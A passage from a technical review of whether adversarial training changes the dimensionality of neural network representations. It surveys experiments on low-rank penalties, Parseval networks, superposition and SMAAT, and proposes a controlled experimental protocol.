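Adversarial training is harder than standard training, so a network may fit its training data less closely by the time training stops. Its features would then be less collapsed towards their class means, which could raise κ a great deal, perhaps even to 143, the value reported for a TRADES network.

Some indirect evidence suggests that robust networks fit more slowly. Seguin and colleagues found that standard networks soon had large maximum logits on nearly all their training images. In robust networks, most of these maximum logits stayed low until very late in the 200 epochs of training, then rose to a similar pattern. For their main comparison, they used robust networks from epoch 40, which had a clean accuracy of 74.0 per cent, against 94.5 per cent for standard ones. They also use a simplified mathematical model to argue that some errors on the training images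 help protect a network from attack. However, they measured logits rather than the dimension of the activations.

If incomplete fitting is the cause, the difference in dimension should disappear with longer training. Su and colleagues' results on neural collapse and Li and colleagues' results on the kernel roughly fit this prediction for PGD training. TRADES features did not collapse even when the loss was near zero, so incomplete fitting explains the κ of 143 only if training stopped early for that network.

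A loose fit would lower the dimension of class regions, as Fort and colleagues found midway through training. Incomplete fitting could therefore explain why dimension rises in activations and falls in input space more directly than any other explanation in the table. But it doesn't explain the lower activation counts that Duan and colleagues found in few-shot learning, unless a poor fit has a different effect there.

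Incomplete fitting could lower or raise the Hessian effective dimension of the parameters. A network that has learned less from its data should have fewer weights determined by the data, which would lower the dimension. But it would also be less confident, which can increase the curvature, as in the temperature example, and so raise the dimension. This measure may also not be meaningful for poorly fitted networks.

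### A more complex boundary

The idea that robustness requires more directions goes back to a drawing by Mądry and colleagues of points surrounded by boxes. An example shows how a more complicated boundary can raise the dimension of activations. Class A has two points, at (−2, 1) and (2, 1), and class B has one point, at (0, 0). A standard classifier can separate the classes with the line y = 0.5, so it needs only one hidden unit, which computes y.

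If an attacker can change each coordinate by up to 0.6, the box around the class B point reaches up to y = 0.6, while the class A boxes on either side reach down to y = 0.4. No straight line can separate the class A boxes from the class B box, but the rule "class A if x is more than 1 from zero" labels every point in every box correctly. A ReLU network needs two units to compute this rule, one for positive x and one for negative x. The activations of the three points then vary in two directions, with a participation ratio of 1.6 instead of 1.

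The next layer can add the two units to get the distance from zero, which is a single number. So a more complicated boundary may raise the dimension in the middle of a network without affecting the penultimate layer, where most studies have measured it. The robust classifier would also depend on more weights, which would tend to raise the parameter count, but the existing evidence mostly shows a fall in that count. Paiton and colleagues also found that boundaries near test images were flatter after adversarial training, which is hard to reconcile with a more complicated boundary. However, they looked only at the parts of the boundary nearest those images.

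In *GRAPE*, Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use effective rank to decide where a robust network needs more capacity. They start adversarial training with a ResNet-18 whose eight main blocks each have a quarter of their usual internal width, then widen one block at a time. For each block, they compute the effective rank r of its output on attacked images, using the singular values of the centred activation table, and divide r by the block's internal width d. They widen the block with the highest r/d by about 15 per cent. For example, if two blocks both have an effective rank of 40 but internal widths of 16 and 64, their scores are 2.5 and 0.63, so they widen the narrower block.

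The tests used CIFAR-10, a perturbation budget of 8/255 and a 20-step PGD attack. Every network needed nearly the same amount of computation to classify an image. "Stabilised" means that training also used a smoothing method based partly on AWP.

| Training | Parameters, relative to the first row | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, fixed widths | 1.00 | 82.7% | 51.7% |
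| Growth guided by effective rank | 0.75 | 82.8% | 53.3% |
| Stabilised, fixed widths | 1.00 | 81.7% | 56.1% |
| Stabilised, growth in a fixed order | 1.00 | 82.5% | 56.5% |
| Stabilised, growth guided by effective rank | 0.79 | 82.4% | 56.9% |

Stabilisation alone provides 4.35 of the full method's 5.24 points of improvement. Once training is stabilised, choosing blocks by effective rank instead of in a fixed order adds only 0.42 points, though the network also has 21 per cent fewer parameters. Effective rank may therefore be a useful guide to where to put capacity. The result is weak evidence that robustness needs more dimensions, because dividing by the width favours narrow blocks whatever their effective rank, and the experiment does not compare effective rank in robust and standard networks.

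### Dimension as a cause rather than a result

Altinisik, Messaoud and colleagues (2025) argue in *Explaining the role of Intrinsic Dimensionality in Adversarial Training* that the dimension a network already has determines what adversarial training does to it, whereas all the explanations so far treat dimension as something that adversarial training changes. They wanted to explain why adversarial training affects vision models and encoder language models differently. Vision models become much more robust but less accurate on clean data. Encoder language models, which turn a whole text into a representation for tasks such as classification, gain less robustness and lose little or no accuracy.

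Their explanation distinguishes attacked examples that stay near the surface on which the data lie (on-manifold) from those that leave it (off-manifold). Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, credit Stutz and colleagues with the earlier view that on-manifold adversarial examples are ordinary generalisation errors. Training on them should therefore improve clean accuracy, while training on off-manifold examples should improve robustness. Altinisik and colleagues expect more off-manifold examples when the data's dimension is low relative to the layer's width. If the data fill 20 flat dimensions of a 768-dimensional layer, on average 2.6 per cent of a random perturbation's squared length lies within those dimensions.

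An earlier version of the work, by Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2024), *Exploiting the Layered Intrinsic Dimensionality of Deep Models for Practical Adversarial Training*, gives the measurements in detail. At each layer, they approximate the data surface by the leading principal components of the training activations. An attacked example counts as off-manifold if these components reconstruct its activations with an error above a chosen threshold. They estimate dimension separately, with the two-nearest-neighbour method, and divide it by the width of the layer. Decoder language models, which generate text word by word, behaved like vision models:

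| Type of network | Networks tested | Relative dimension with depth | Where attacked examples stray most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder language models | BERT, RoBERTa | Falls | Last layers |
| Decoder language models | LLaMA-2-7b, Vicuna, Mistral-7b | Rises | First or early layers |
| Vision models | ViT, DeiT, VGG-13 | Rises | First or early layers |

The pattern fits the hypothesis, but other differences between the networks could also produce it. The attacks on encoders replaced words with similar words, which keeps the input close to real text, while the attacks on vision models changed pixel values. For the decoders, the training activations came from general prompts and the attacked examples from harmful ones, so some of the reconstruction error may reflect the change of topic. In VGG-13, dividing the dimension by the layer width can also make the relative dimension rise. Earlier work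 found that the dimension rises and then falls with depth in vision networks, but their later layers are so much narrower that the relative dimension keeps rising.

Altinisik and colleagues used the hypothesis to design a training method, SMAAT, which perturbs the activations at the layer with the lowest dimension (the last layer, in encoders) instead of the input. The table gives BERT's accuracy, averaged over three word-substitution attacks. FreeLB++ is an existing method that perturbs the first layer.

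| Task | Standard | FreeLB++ | SMAAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (news topics) | 34.2% | 47.1% | 73.5% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 8.7% | 32.6% | 67.4% |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 8.0% | 10.6% | 75.9% |

SMAAT had almost the same clean accuracy as standard training. It also used less GPU time than ordinary adversarial training, though the two versions of the work differ on how much less. The 2024 version reports 25 to 33 per cent of the usual GPU time, while the 2025 abstract reports a reduction of 25 to 33 per cent.

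In a further test on Yelp, BERT became more robust as the perturbation moved to later layers. For a ViT and LLaMA-2-7b, whose relative dimension is higher in later layers, training only at the last layer did no better than standard training. Both results agree with the hypothesis, but dimension and depth change together in these networks, so the tests cannot show which one matters. Separating them would require a network whose lowest-dimensional layer is in the middle.

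SMAAT's results also bear on whether robustness requires lower-dimensional activations. For BERT, Altinisik and colleagues froze all the layers before the perturbed one and trained only the classifier on top. This training therefore left the activations that reach the classifier, and their dimension, unchanged. If the rise from 8 to 76 per cent on Yelp is real, it required no change in the representation.

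Confidence could explain some of that rise. Word-substitution attacks usually choose replacements based on how they change the network's confidence, and *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* warns that extreme over- or underconfidence can disrupt this search. Retraining only the final classifier could easily change confidence in this way. Adjusting the temperature so that both networks are equally confident before the attack would test this, but the 2024 version reports no such check.

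## Testing the reverse direction: networks made low-dimensional on purpose

If low dimension makes a network robust, forcing a network into fewer dimensions should make it harder to fool, even without training on attacked images. Several groups tried this between 2017 and 2023 by restricting a network's activations or its weight matrices. Some of the restricted networks did better under attack, but much of the largest gain came from an attack that did not work properly, and other networks became more robust while using more dimensions.

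PGD follows the gradient of the loss, so it can fail on an easily fooled network if the gradients point in unhelpful directions or are close to zero, as in the temperature example of the previous section. Researchers call this gradient masking. One way to check for it is to compute perturbations on an ordinary network and transfer them to the network being tested. An attacker with full access could use those perturbations too, so the tested network's true robust accuracy can't be higher than its accuracy on them.

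### A low-rank penalty on activations

The most direct test comes from Sanyal, Kanade and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via Deep Low-Rank Representations*. They wanted the activations of the whole training set to lie in one subspace of r dimensions. Projecting each batch onto its own leading components would not achieve this, because different batches could end up in different subspaces. Instead they attached an extra matrix W, with a rank of at most r, to the chosen layer and added two penalties to the loss:

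$$\mathcal{L}_c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \lVert W^\top(a_i+b) - (a_i+b)\rVert^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_n = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \big|\,1-\lVert a_i\rVert\,\big|$$

Here aᵢ is the activation vector for image i and b is a learned shift. The first penalty grows with the part of the activations that W cannot reproduce. Every batch shares the same W, so this penalty pushes activations from all batches towards the same subspace. A network could also reduce it by shrinking its activations towards zero, which happened in practice, so the second penalty keeps their length near 1. W is not used for the network's predictions and is dropped after training.

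Sanyal and colleagues applied the penalty just before the final layer, with a target rank of 100. In a second version of their ResNet-18, they also applied it before the last block, which receives 16,384 activations, with a target rank of 500. All the networks trained on clean images only. The table gives their accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 20 steps of PGD. "Direct" attacks use the network's own gradients, and "transferred" attacks are generated on a standard network.

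| Network | Clean | Direct, 8/255 | Transferred, 8/255 | Direct, 20/255 | Transferred, 20/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, standard | 94.6% | 26.7% | – | 2.3% | – |
| ResNet-18, penalty on one layer | 94.9% | 31.3% | 60.8% | 15.7% | 23.6% |
| ResNet-18, penalty on two layers | 94.5% | 37.6% | 62.5% | 23.6% | 25.8% |
| ResNet-50, standard | 95.4% | 31.0% | – | 4.5% | – |
| ResNet-50, penalty on one layer | 95.4% | 78.5% | 56.8% | 76.6% | 20.6% |

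The ResNet-50's accuracy under direct attack overstates its robustness. At 20/255, its accuracy is 76.6 per cent under direct attack but only 20.6 per cent under perturbations made for a different network, so at least 56 points of the direct figure are an artefact. Its accuracy under direct attack also hardly changes when the perturbation budget more than doubles. Sanyal and colleagues included transferred attacks because of possible gradient masking, but they still presented the direct figures as evidence of robustness. On CIFAR-100, with its classes merged into 20 groups, the penalised ResNet-50 is also more accurate under direct attack at 20/255 (29.8 per cent) than under transferred attack (20.9 per cent).

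The ResNet-18 results are more believable, because the direct attack is the stronger one there. The penalty adds about 5 points at 8/255 when applied to one layer and 11 when applied to two. But the attack seems to have been weak here too. The standard ResNet-18 kept 26.7 per cent accuracy, whereas a standard ResNet-18 in *Truth or Backpropaganda?* (Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2019) fell to zero on the same data with the same budget and number of steps. The 11-point gain might disappear under an attack that strong. Sanyal and colleagues also noticed that an image pushed into the wrong class could return to the right one as the attack continued. They concluded that attacks running for a fixed number of steps are much weaker than attacks that stop at the first success.

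They also measured how large a perturbation had to be to fool a ResNet-18 on 99 per cent of images. With DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly steps towards the nearest estimated decision boundary, the average was 1.6 per cent of the image's length for the standard network and 17 per cent for the network with one penalised layer. But DeepFool perturbations made on the standard network fooled the penalised one at only 4.7 per cent of the image's length. The real improvement is therefore at most about threefold, rather than the elevenfold suggested by the averages, assuming the 1.6 per cent is accurate.

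The penalty probably does reduce sensitivity somewhat. When each pixel had a 40 per cent chance of receiving random noise, applying the penalty to one layer raised ResNet-18's accuracy from 57.7 to 75.1 per cent. This test uses no gradients, so gradient masking can't explain the gain. But a network that resists random noise can still be vulnerable to adversarial attacks.

It is also doubtful that the number of dimensions was responsible. Before the final layer, a standard network already had nearly all its variance in about ten directions, as neural collapse would predict, so a target rank of 100 could only reduce the small amount of variance outside them. Sanyal and colleagues then built a network with an explicit bottleneck, a layer of the same rank in the same position that stayed in place during prediction. The bottleneck enforces the limit that the penalty only encourages, but it gave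 little or no extra robustness and was sometimes worse than no restriction. They suggest that a bottleneck blocks useful gradients early in training. If so, how a network reaches a low rank matters more than the rank itself.

Another of their comparisons separates the size of a network's response from its dimension. Spectral normalisation caps the largest singular value of each weight matrix, which limits how much a layer can stretch its input but doesn't require the matrix to have a low rank. It raised the accuracy of ResNet-50 at 8/255 from 31.0 to 43.8 per cent. Pruning 70 per cent of the weights lowered the accuracy to 14.5 per cent.

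### Reducing the rank of the weights

Most other experiments restrict the weight matrices, which is easier but affects the activations only indirectly. Suppose two units receive (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (2, −2) for three images. These points lie on a line, as the outputs of a rank-1 weight matrix must. After a ReLU they become (1, 0), (0, 1) and (2, 0), which form a triangle and therefore vary in two directions. Sanyal and colleagues tested this in a network by forcing the values entering a ReLU layer to have rank 100. The values leaving it had full rank, although the first 100 directions still held 94 per cent of the variance.

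Langenberg, Balda and colleagues (2019), in *On the Effect of Low-Rank Weights on Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks*, studied the link in both directions. If σᵢ are the singular values of a weight matrix, they define its effective rank as

$$\bar r(W) = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}}$$

This measure is the square root of the participation ratio formula applied to the singular values, so it equals √k for k equal singular values. It is different from Roy and Vetterli's effective rank.

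The experiments used two small networks, one with five hidden layers of 20 units for handwritten digits (MNIST) and a convolutional one for pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST). Both were trained normally, then on images attacked with a budget of 0.05. The second stage of training lowered the effective rank of some weight matrices, most clearly in the first layer of the digit network and only slightly in the second layer of the clothing network.

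Langenberg and colleagues trained networks on clean images with one penalty on the sum of the weight matrices' singular values, which favours low rank, and another on the absolute values of the weights, which favours sparsity. Without these penalties, single-step and PGD attacks changed the label of nearly every image that the networks classified correctly. With them, the attacks succeeded much less often, though still more often than against adversarially trained networks. With the strongest penalties, clean accuracy fell from 95.1 to 93.3 per cent on digits and from 90.4 to 84.0 per cent on clothing.

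The attack seems to have been adequate here, since it defeated the standard networks almost completely. But the penalties shrink the weights as well as lowering their rank. Halving every singular value halves the first penalty and halves how far a perturbation can move the layer's output, but leaves the effective rank unchanged. So we can't tell from this experiment whether lower rank or smaller weights helped.

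Goldblum and colleagues responded directly to these claims with larger networks. They changed the rank of already trained networks in two ways. To lower it, they replaced each weight matrix with a low-rank approximation, retrained the network and repeated the process. To raise it, they clipped the singular values so that they became more equal. Both methods changed the effective rank as intended. These are the results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD:

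| Training | Rank of weights | Clean | 1/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Unchanged | 94.7% | 32.0% | 0.0% |
| Standard | Lowered | 94.4% | 31.5% | 0.0% |
| Standard | Raised | 93.7% | 22.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial | Unchanged | 79.4% | 74.3% | 35.4% |
| Adversarial | Lowered | 78.3% | 73.2% | 33.7% |
| Adversarial | Raised | 80.0% | 74.9% | 35.6% |

Lowering the rank never improved robustness. In adversarially trained networks it reduced robustness by one to two points, and the networks with raised rank were at least as robust as the originals. Results were similar for a ResNet-18 without skip connections and on CIFAR-100. Goldblum and colleagues conclude that low-rank weights are not required for robustness and do not produce it.

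They also say that rank plays little or no role, which is too strong for the networks with standard training. Raising their rank lowered accuracy by 10 points at 1/255, and by 12.5 points in the version without skip connections. Something about making the singular values more equal evidently did harm, at least at a budget this small. The differences of one or two points among the adversarially trained networks are harder to interpret because they could be normal variation between training runs.

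### Why low rank can make a network more fragile

In some experiments, low-rank weights made robustness clearly worse. *Robust Low-Rank Training via Approximate Orthonormal Constraints* (Savostianova, Ceruti and colleagues, 2023) studied networks that store each weight matrix as a product of thin matrices to save memory. For a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, removing half the parameters means a rank of about 115, and removing 80 per cent means about 49.

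Savostianova and colleagues attribute the fragility to the condition number, which for a weight matrix is its largest singular value divided by its smallest non-zero one. Suppose a layer has singular values of 10 and 0.1, and the information that identifies an image is a signal of length 1 in the weaker direction. The layer shrinks the signal to 0.1. A perturbation of length 0.05 in the stronger direction grows to 0.5, five times the size of the signal. If both singular values were 1, the perturbation would remain a twentieth the size of the signal. In a small network trained on MNIST, condition numbers grew moderately during ordinary training but rose sharply under three common low-rank methods. They think the singular values become so unequal because the network has to compensate for its missing parameters.

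Their own method, CondLR, also trains low-rank matrices but resets any singular value that leaves a narrow band. With a tolerance of 0.1, the largest singular value can exceed the smallest by at most 10 per cent. They tested a VGG16 network on CIFAR-10 against a single-step attack with a budget of 0.006, about 1.5/255. The unrestricted network was 46.4 per cent accurate under this attack.

| Low-rank method | Half the parameters removed | 80% removed |
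|---|---|---|
| Plain factorisation | 38.6% | 32.3% |
| Pruning of singular values | 37.4% | 30.7% |
| Dynamical low-rank training | 32.3% | 28.8% |
| CondLR, tolerance 0 | 41.6% | 42.4% |
| CondLR, tolerance 0.1 | 52.1% | 37.6% |
| CondLR, tolerance 0.5 | 48.8% | 37.9% |

The three ordinary methods all lost robustness, more so at the lower rank. With half the parameters removed, CondLR was more robust than the unrestricted network at tolerances of 0.1 and 0.5 but less robust at a tolerance of 0. With 80 per cent removed, it was less robust at all three. So a low-rank network can keep some robustness if its singular values stay nearly equal, although the robustness seems to come from the equal singular values rather than the low rank.

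Equal singular values alone did not improve robustness either. A full-rank network trained to have a condition number of 1 in every layer scored 45.1 per cent, slightly below the unrestricted network. The best CondLR network's gain of nearly 6 points is provisional because a single-step attack is a weak test, particularly with such a small budget. The drops in robustness under the other methods are more reliable because a better attack could only lower those networks' scores, though it would lower the unrestricted network's score too.

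### Networks that gain robustness with more dimensions

Parseval networks take the idea of equal singular values further and apply it without reducing the rank. Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017), in *Parseval Networks*, wanted to stop perturbations from growing as they pass through the layers. If each of ten layers can stretch a perturbation by a factor of 1.5, the whole network can stretch it by a factor of 58. After each ordinary training step, they therefore adjust the weights with a small constant β:

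$$W \leftarrow (1+\beta)W - \beta WW^\top W$$

This changes each singular value s to s + βs(1 − s²), which is closer to 1 whether s started above or below it. Repeating the step brings all the singular values close to 1, which gives the matrix nearly the highest possible effective rank. They also replace the sums that combine branches of the network with weighted averages, which cannot enlarge a perturbation.

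In wide residual networks, the constraint improved accuracy under a single-step attack. When the perturbation was 1 per cent of the image's length, accuracy rose from 76.6 to 81.8 per cent on CIFAR-10 and from 44.6 to 55.4 per cent on CIFAR-100. Adversarial training without the constraint reached 86.8 and 56.7 per cent, respectively.

Cisse and colleagues also counted the components needed to account for 99 per cent of the covariance of the activations. They used networks with four fully connected hidden layers of 2,048 units, trained on CIFAR-10. The table gives the count as a percentage of the 2,048 dimensions.

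| Hidden layer | Standard | Adversarial training | Parseval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.6% | 73.6% | 89.0% |
| 2 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 82.6% |
| 3 | 0.5% | 0.4% | 81.9% |
| 4 | 0.5% | 0.4% | 56.0% |

In the last hidden layer, the adversarially trained network used about 8 dimensions and the Parseval network about 1,150, yet Cisse and colleagues found the two about equally robust on CIFAR-10. If this holds, a network can be robust with either very few or very many dimensions. The standard network used about 10, so adversarial training hardly changed the number, which agrees with the small changes that *Adversarial Feature Desensitization* later reported.

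These numbers warrant caution for two reasons. Cisse and colleagues did not subtract the average activations before computing the covariance, so a large average could explain much of the low counts in the first two columns. They also trained with single-step attacks and tested robustness only with single-step attacks. Two networks that look equally robust here might differ under PGD.

A higher dimension also went with more robustness in one of the experiments of Nassar, Sokol and colleagues (2020), in *On 1/n neural representation and robustness*. Earlier recordings from the visual cortex of mice had found that the nth eigenvalue of the neurons' covariance matrix was roughly proportional to 1/n. To give artificial networks the same spectrum, Nassar and colleagues penalised departures from it, starting at the tenth eigenvalue:

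$$R = \frac{\beta}{N}\sum_{n\ge 10}\Big[\big(\lambda_n/\gamma_n - 1\big)^2 + \max\big(0,\ \lambda_n/\gamma_n - 1\big)\Big]$$

Here γₙ is the target for eigenvalue λₙ, N is the number of units and β sets the strength. The second term further penalizes eigenvalues that are too large, because theory suggests a spectrum that decays too slowly makes the representation change abruptly with the input.

They first trained a network with one hidden layer of 2,000 units on clean MNIST digits. With the penalty, it was much more robust to both a single-step attack and 40 steps of PGD, and it needed many more components to reach 90 per cent of the variance. The result held over three training runs.

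Raising the dimension further did not make the networks more robust. Nassar and colleagues whitened the second of three hidden layers, which makes its activations vary equally in every direction and so gives it the highest possible dimension. These networks were extremely fragile. Imposing the 1/n spectrum on the last layer did not restore robustness in the fully connected network, but it helped a convolutional one. Over 2,000 units, a pure 1/n spectrum has a participation ratio of about 41 and needs about 880 components to capture 90 per cent of the variance, while a flat spectrum has a ratio of 2,000 and needs 1,800.

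Whitening does harm because it scales up low-variance directions, along with anything an attacker adds to them. If a direction has a standard deviation of 0.01, whitening multiplies everything in it by 100. A high dimension can therefore come from amplifying faint, fragile variation or, as in Parseval networks, from passing many directions through at about their original size, and the dimension counts alone would not distinguish the two.

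A 2020 result from Leavitt and Morcos better supports a link between low dimension and robustness. They trained networks with different levels of class selectivity, meaning how strongly individual units respond to particular classes. The more selective networks had lower-dimensional early layers and were more accurate under gradient-based attacks, but less accurate on ordinary image corruptions. Attacks also increased the dimension of early activations more than corruptions did. However, Leavitt and Morcos controlled selectivity rather than dimension, so either could be responsible for the robustness. The more selective networks also had more variable input gradients, which might make them harder to attack with gradients without making them truly robust.

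### Too few dimensions for the features

Superposition gives another reason to doubt that low dimension causes robustness, because features packed into fewer dimensions interfere more. The earlier toy networks varied this crowding by making features rarer. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) instead controls it by narrowing a layer, which is closer to the question here. The paper's simplest network receives evidence for k classes, compresses it linearly into m numbers, and must output the class with the most evidence.

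For this network they derive the best attack exactly. If Wₑ is the compressing matrix and w_j and w_k are the directions that the output layer uses to score classes j and k, the perturbation of a given Euclidean length that does most to change the answer from j to k satisfies

$$\delta \propto W_e^\top (w_k - w_j)$$

The formula implies that an attacker should change the evidence for every class whose direction overlaps with w_k − w_j, including classes that are neither the true label nor the target.

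For example, suppose there are six classes with one input each, and the first input is 1 while the others are 0. If the layer has six dimensions, the classes' directions can all be perpendicular. The shortest perturbation that reaches a decision boundary then has a length of 0.71, and it makes the first input and one other equal at 0.5, where the correct answer is a tie. If the layer has two dimensions, with the six directions evenly spaced at 60 degrees, a perturbation of length 0.29 reaches a boundary. Any larger perturbation in the same direction changes the network's answer. The first input is still 0.92 at the boundary and no other is above 0.17, so the correct answer hasn't changed, and reducing the layer to two dimensions has created a true adversarial example.

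Stevinson and colleagues compared the perturbations predicted by the formula with those found by PGD, for up to 90 classes represented in 30 dimensions. The cosine similarity was between 0.92 and 0.97, where 1 means the same direction. They also trained vision transformers on real images with a narrow layer before the classifier, as small as 20 dimensions for the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, and found that attacks had the structure their theory predicts. They report that weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, can also lower the rank of a representation enough to cause this effect without a deliberately narrow layer.

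They describe superposition as sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability, so removing it would not make every network robust. The argument also applies only when a layer has fewer dimensions than it needs. Neural collapse shows that nine dimensions are enough for the ten classes of CIFAR-10, but they may be too few for the other features the layer has to carry.

### What kind of low dimension helps

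Langenberg and colleagues prove a result for linear classifiers that suggests when a lower dimension should help. An attack can shift a linear classifier's score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. If the clean images lie in a subspace, projecting every input onto it leaves the clean images' scores unchanged but removes the classifier's response to perturbations outside the subspace.

Suppose the images vary only in the first of two inputs, and the weights are (1, 1). The second weight has no effect on clean images, but an attacker can use it. Projection changes the weights to (1, 0) and halves the largest shift from 2ε to ε. However, if the images lie along the direction (3, 1) and the weights are (1, 0), projection changes the weights to (0.9, 0.3) and raises the largest shift from ε to 1.2ε. The theorem therefore requires that projection does not make the weights less sparse. This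 condition is unnecessary if the budget limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation, because projection never lengthens the weight vector.

Low dimension seems most likely to help when the network stops responding to directions that clean images hardly use. This would explain why Sanyal and colleagues' ResNet-18 gained more when they applied the penalty both before the last block and before the final layer than when they applied it only before the final layer, since a standard network's activations still vary in many directions before the last block. It would also explain why whitening, which makes the network respond more to the directions clean images hardly use, was so harmful. But the ResNet-18's 11-point gain was measured under an attack that left a standard network with 26.7 per cent accuracy, and none of the experiments that imposed low rank used AutoAttack or an attack tailored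 to the restriction.

There is much less evidence that simply reducing the number of dimensions helps. In the experiment by Goldblum and colleagues, PGD reduced the standard network's accuracy to zero, and lower-rank weights did not help. Plain factorisation and explicit bottlenecks also limit the number of directions, but the network can still respond strongly along the remaining ones, and an attacker needs only one of those.

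## Designing experiments that separate the explanations

Most studies so far compare networks that differ in several ways at once, so their results fit more than one explanation. The protocol proposed here is meant to separate the explanations. Nobody seems to have run it as a whole, though most of its parts have precedents, some in language models. The first step is to measure how dimension changes with the perturbation budget. The second is to check whether treatments that don't use attacked images produce the same change, and the third is to alter one suspected cause at a time.

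### The base comparison

*Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) provides a design to follow. Elimadi made seven copies of GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters, and continued training each on the same billion tokens (words or parts of words) in the same order. One copy had ordinary training, and the other six also trained on attacked inputs, one for each combination of three attack budgets and two weights on the attacked loss. With stronger adversarial training, the eigenvalues of the activations' covariance matrix declined faster from largest to smallest, which usually means a lower effective dimension. This supports the activation version of the claim in a language model, but each setting had only one training run.

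An equivalent for image classifiers would go as follows:

1. Choose eight random initialisations of a ResNet-18. Train each on CIFAR-10 with PGD at budgets of 0, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, with the images in the same order and without AWP. This gives 32 networks.
2. Train them all for the same number of epochs, long enough for the training error to reach zero, and save each network at regular intervals.
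3. Run the 10,000 test images through every saved network in three versions: clean, with random noise, and attacked. Generate the attacks separately for each network.
4. After each of the eight main blocks, average the activations over the grid. Compute the participation ratio, the effective rank and κ, along with the total variance.
5. Measure robust accuracy with AutoAttack.

Using the same initialisations at every budget allows networks to be compared in pairs. If the budget had no effect on dimension, the chance of dimension changing in the same direction in all eight pairs would be 1 in 128. With three pairs it would be 1 in 4.

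The noisy images show whether a change depends on the perturbation's direction or only on its size. Explaining the κ values of 12 and 143 in *The Easy Path to Robustness* also requires eight networks trained using TRADES with a perturbation size of 8/255.

Elimadi checked for gradient masking by comparing a one-step attack with a ten-step one. A model passed if the two losses differed by no more than 0.10 nats (the unit of loss when using natural logarithms). Two of the six adversarially trained models failed. Experiments on image classifiers should include a similar check, but if a network fails, they should use a stronger attack rather than exclude it.

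### Why dropping inaccurate networks biases the comparison

Requiring a minimum accuracy for image classifiers could exclude many more robust networks than standard ones from the comparison, because adversarial training usually lowers their clean accuracy. Elimadi set minimums on a grammatical task, at 85 per cent for adversarially trained models and 90 per cent for the standard one, but these excluded no models because all seven scored above 99 per cent.

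Suppose adversarial training has no effect on dimension. Under both standard and adversarial training, half of the networks fit their data well and have a participation ratio of 10, and the other half fit badly and have a ratio of 30. The well-fitted networks have a clean accuracy of 95 per cent after standard training and 85 per cent after adversarial training, and the badly fitted ones have 91 and 81 per cent. If we compare only networks with at least 83 per cent clean accuracy, we keep all the standard networks, whose average ratio is 20, but only the well-fitted adversarially trained ones, whose ratio is 10. The accuracy filter therefore makes adversarial training appear to halve the dimension.

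Adjusting for final accuracy in a statistical model does not solve the problem. Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto (2013) note in *Experimental designs for identifying causal mechanisms* that a standard method of causal analysis cannot handle confounding variables that the treatment has affected, even if researchers have measured them. Final accuracy is such a variable, so it is safer to fix the length of training in advance, report every run and plot dimension against accuracy.

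On a second task, Elimadi's most robust model used fewer features than the standard one, but it was also less accurate (0.44 compared with 0.67). Elimadi points out that the lower feature count could reflect the weaker performance.

### Controls without attacked images

Each of these controls reproduces one side effect of adversarial training in networks that never train on attacked images. These networks should use the same eight initialisations.

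- **Random noise of equal size.** Change every pixel value by exactly 8/255, up or down at random. This gives the longest perturbation that the budget allows. Noise drawn evenly between −8/255 and 8/255 would be only about 58 per cent as long, so it would be a weaker treatment than PGD, which pushes many values to the limit.
- **AWP on clean images.** This flattens the loss without attacking the input. It would also help to show how much of the fall in Hessian effective dimension that Khachaturov and Mullins reported came from AWP alone.
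- **Label smoothing.** Ordinary training aims for a probability of 1 for the right class. Label smoothing sets a lower target and divides the rest among the other classes. A target of 0.65, with about 0.039 for each wrong class, would bring a standard network's confidence close to that of a robust one. Smoothing may also change the features, so the comparison should include standard networks with a raised temperature, which leaves the activations unchanged.
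- **Early stopping.** Take the saved versions of each standard network that come closest to the robust network's training loss. There are two losses to match, because the robust network has one loss on clean images and a higher one on attacked images. If a standard network stopped at a similar loss also had a κ near 143, the contrast in *The Easy Path to Robustness* would not require an explanation that involves attacks.

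Early stopping avoids the problem with filtering because it keeps every initialisation in the comparison. But it changes how long a network trains, so a match in dimension would be suggestive rather than conclusive.

### Planting a known number of fragile features

With synthetic data, a researcher can choose the number of fragile features. Elimadi did this in the earlier toy networks, but those fragile features were so faint that losing them could change the dimension only slightly.

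Tanner and colleagues' model is a better template. It divides the inputs into blocks and separately sets each block's variance, exposure to attack, protection during training and importance for the label, so a feature can be easy to attack and still have high variance. Their analysis also suggests using at least two kinds of feature, because with a single block and plenty of data, every form of adversarial training performs equally well.

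Suppose a researcher makes three data sets, each with 10 robust features and either 0, 20 or 40 fragile ones. All the features help predict the label, and they vary independently within each class. In some middle layer, the standard network gives each feature its own direction with a variance of 1. The table gives illustrative numbers for three possible results of adversarial training. Each entry is the participation ratio within a class, followed by κ.

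| Network | No fragile features | 20 fragile features | 40 fragile features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10 and 10 | 30 and 29 | 50 and 48 |
| Robust, fragile features dropped | 10 and 10 | 10 and 10 | 10 and 10 |
| Robust, five other directions lost | 5 and 5 | 25 and 24 | 45 and 43 |
| Robust, fragile features weakened | 10 and 10 | 13.7 and 24 | 17.9 and 43 |

If adversarial training drops the fragile features, the participation ratio falls by exactly the number planted in the data set, and it does not fall when none are planted. If the network instead loses five other directions, the ratio falls by the same amount for every data set, so fragile features cannot be the cause.

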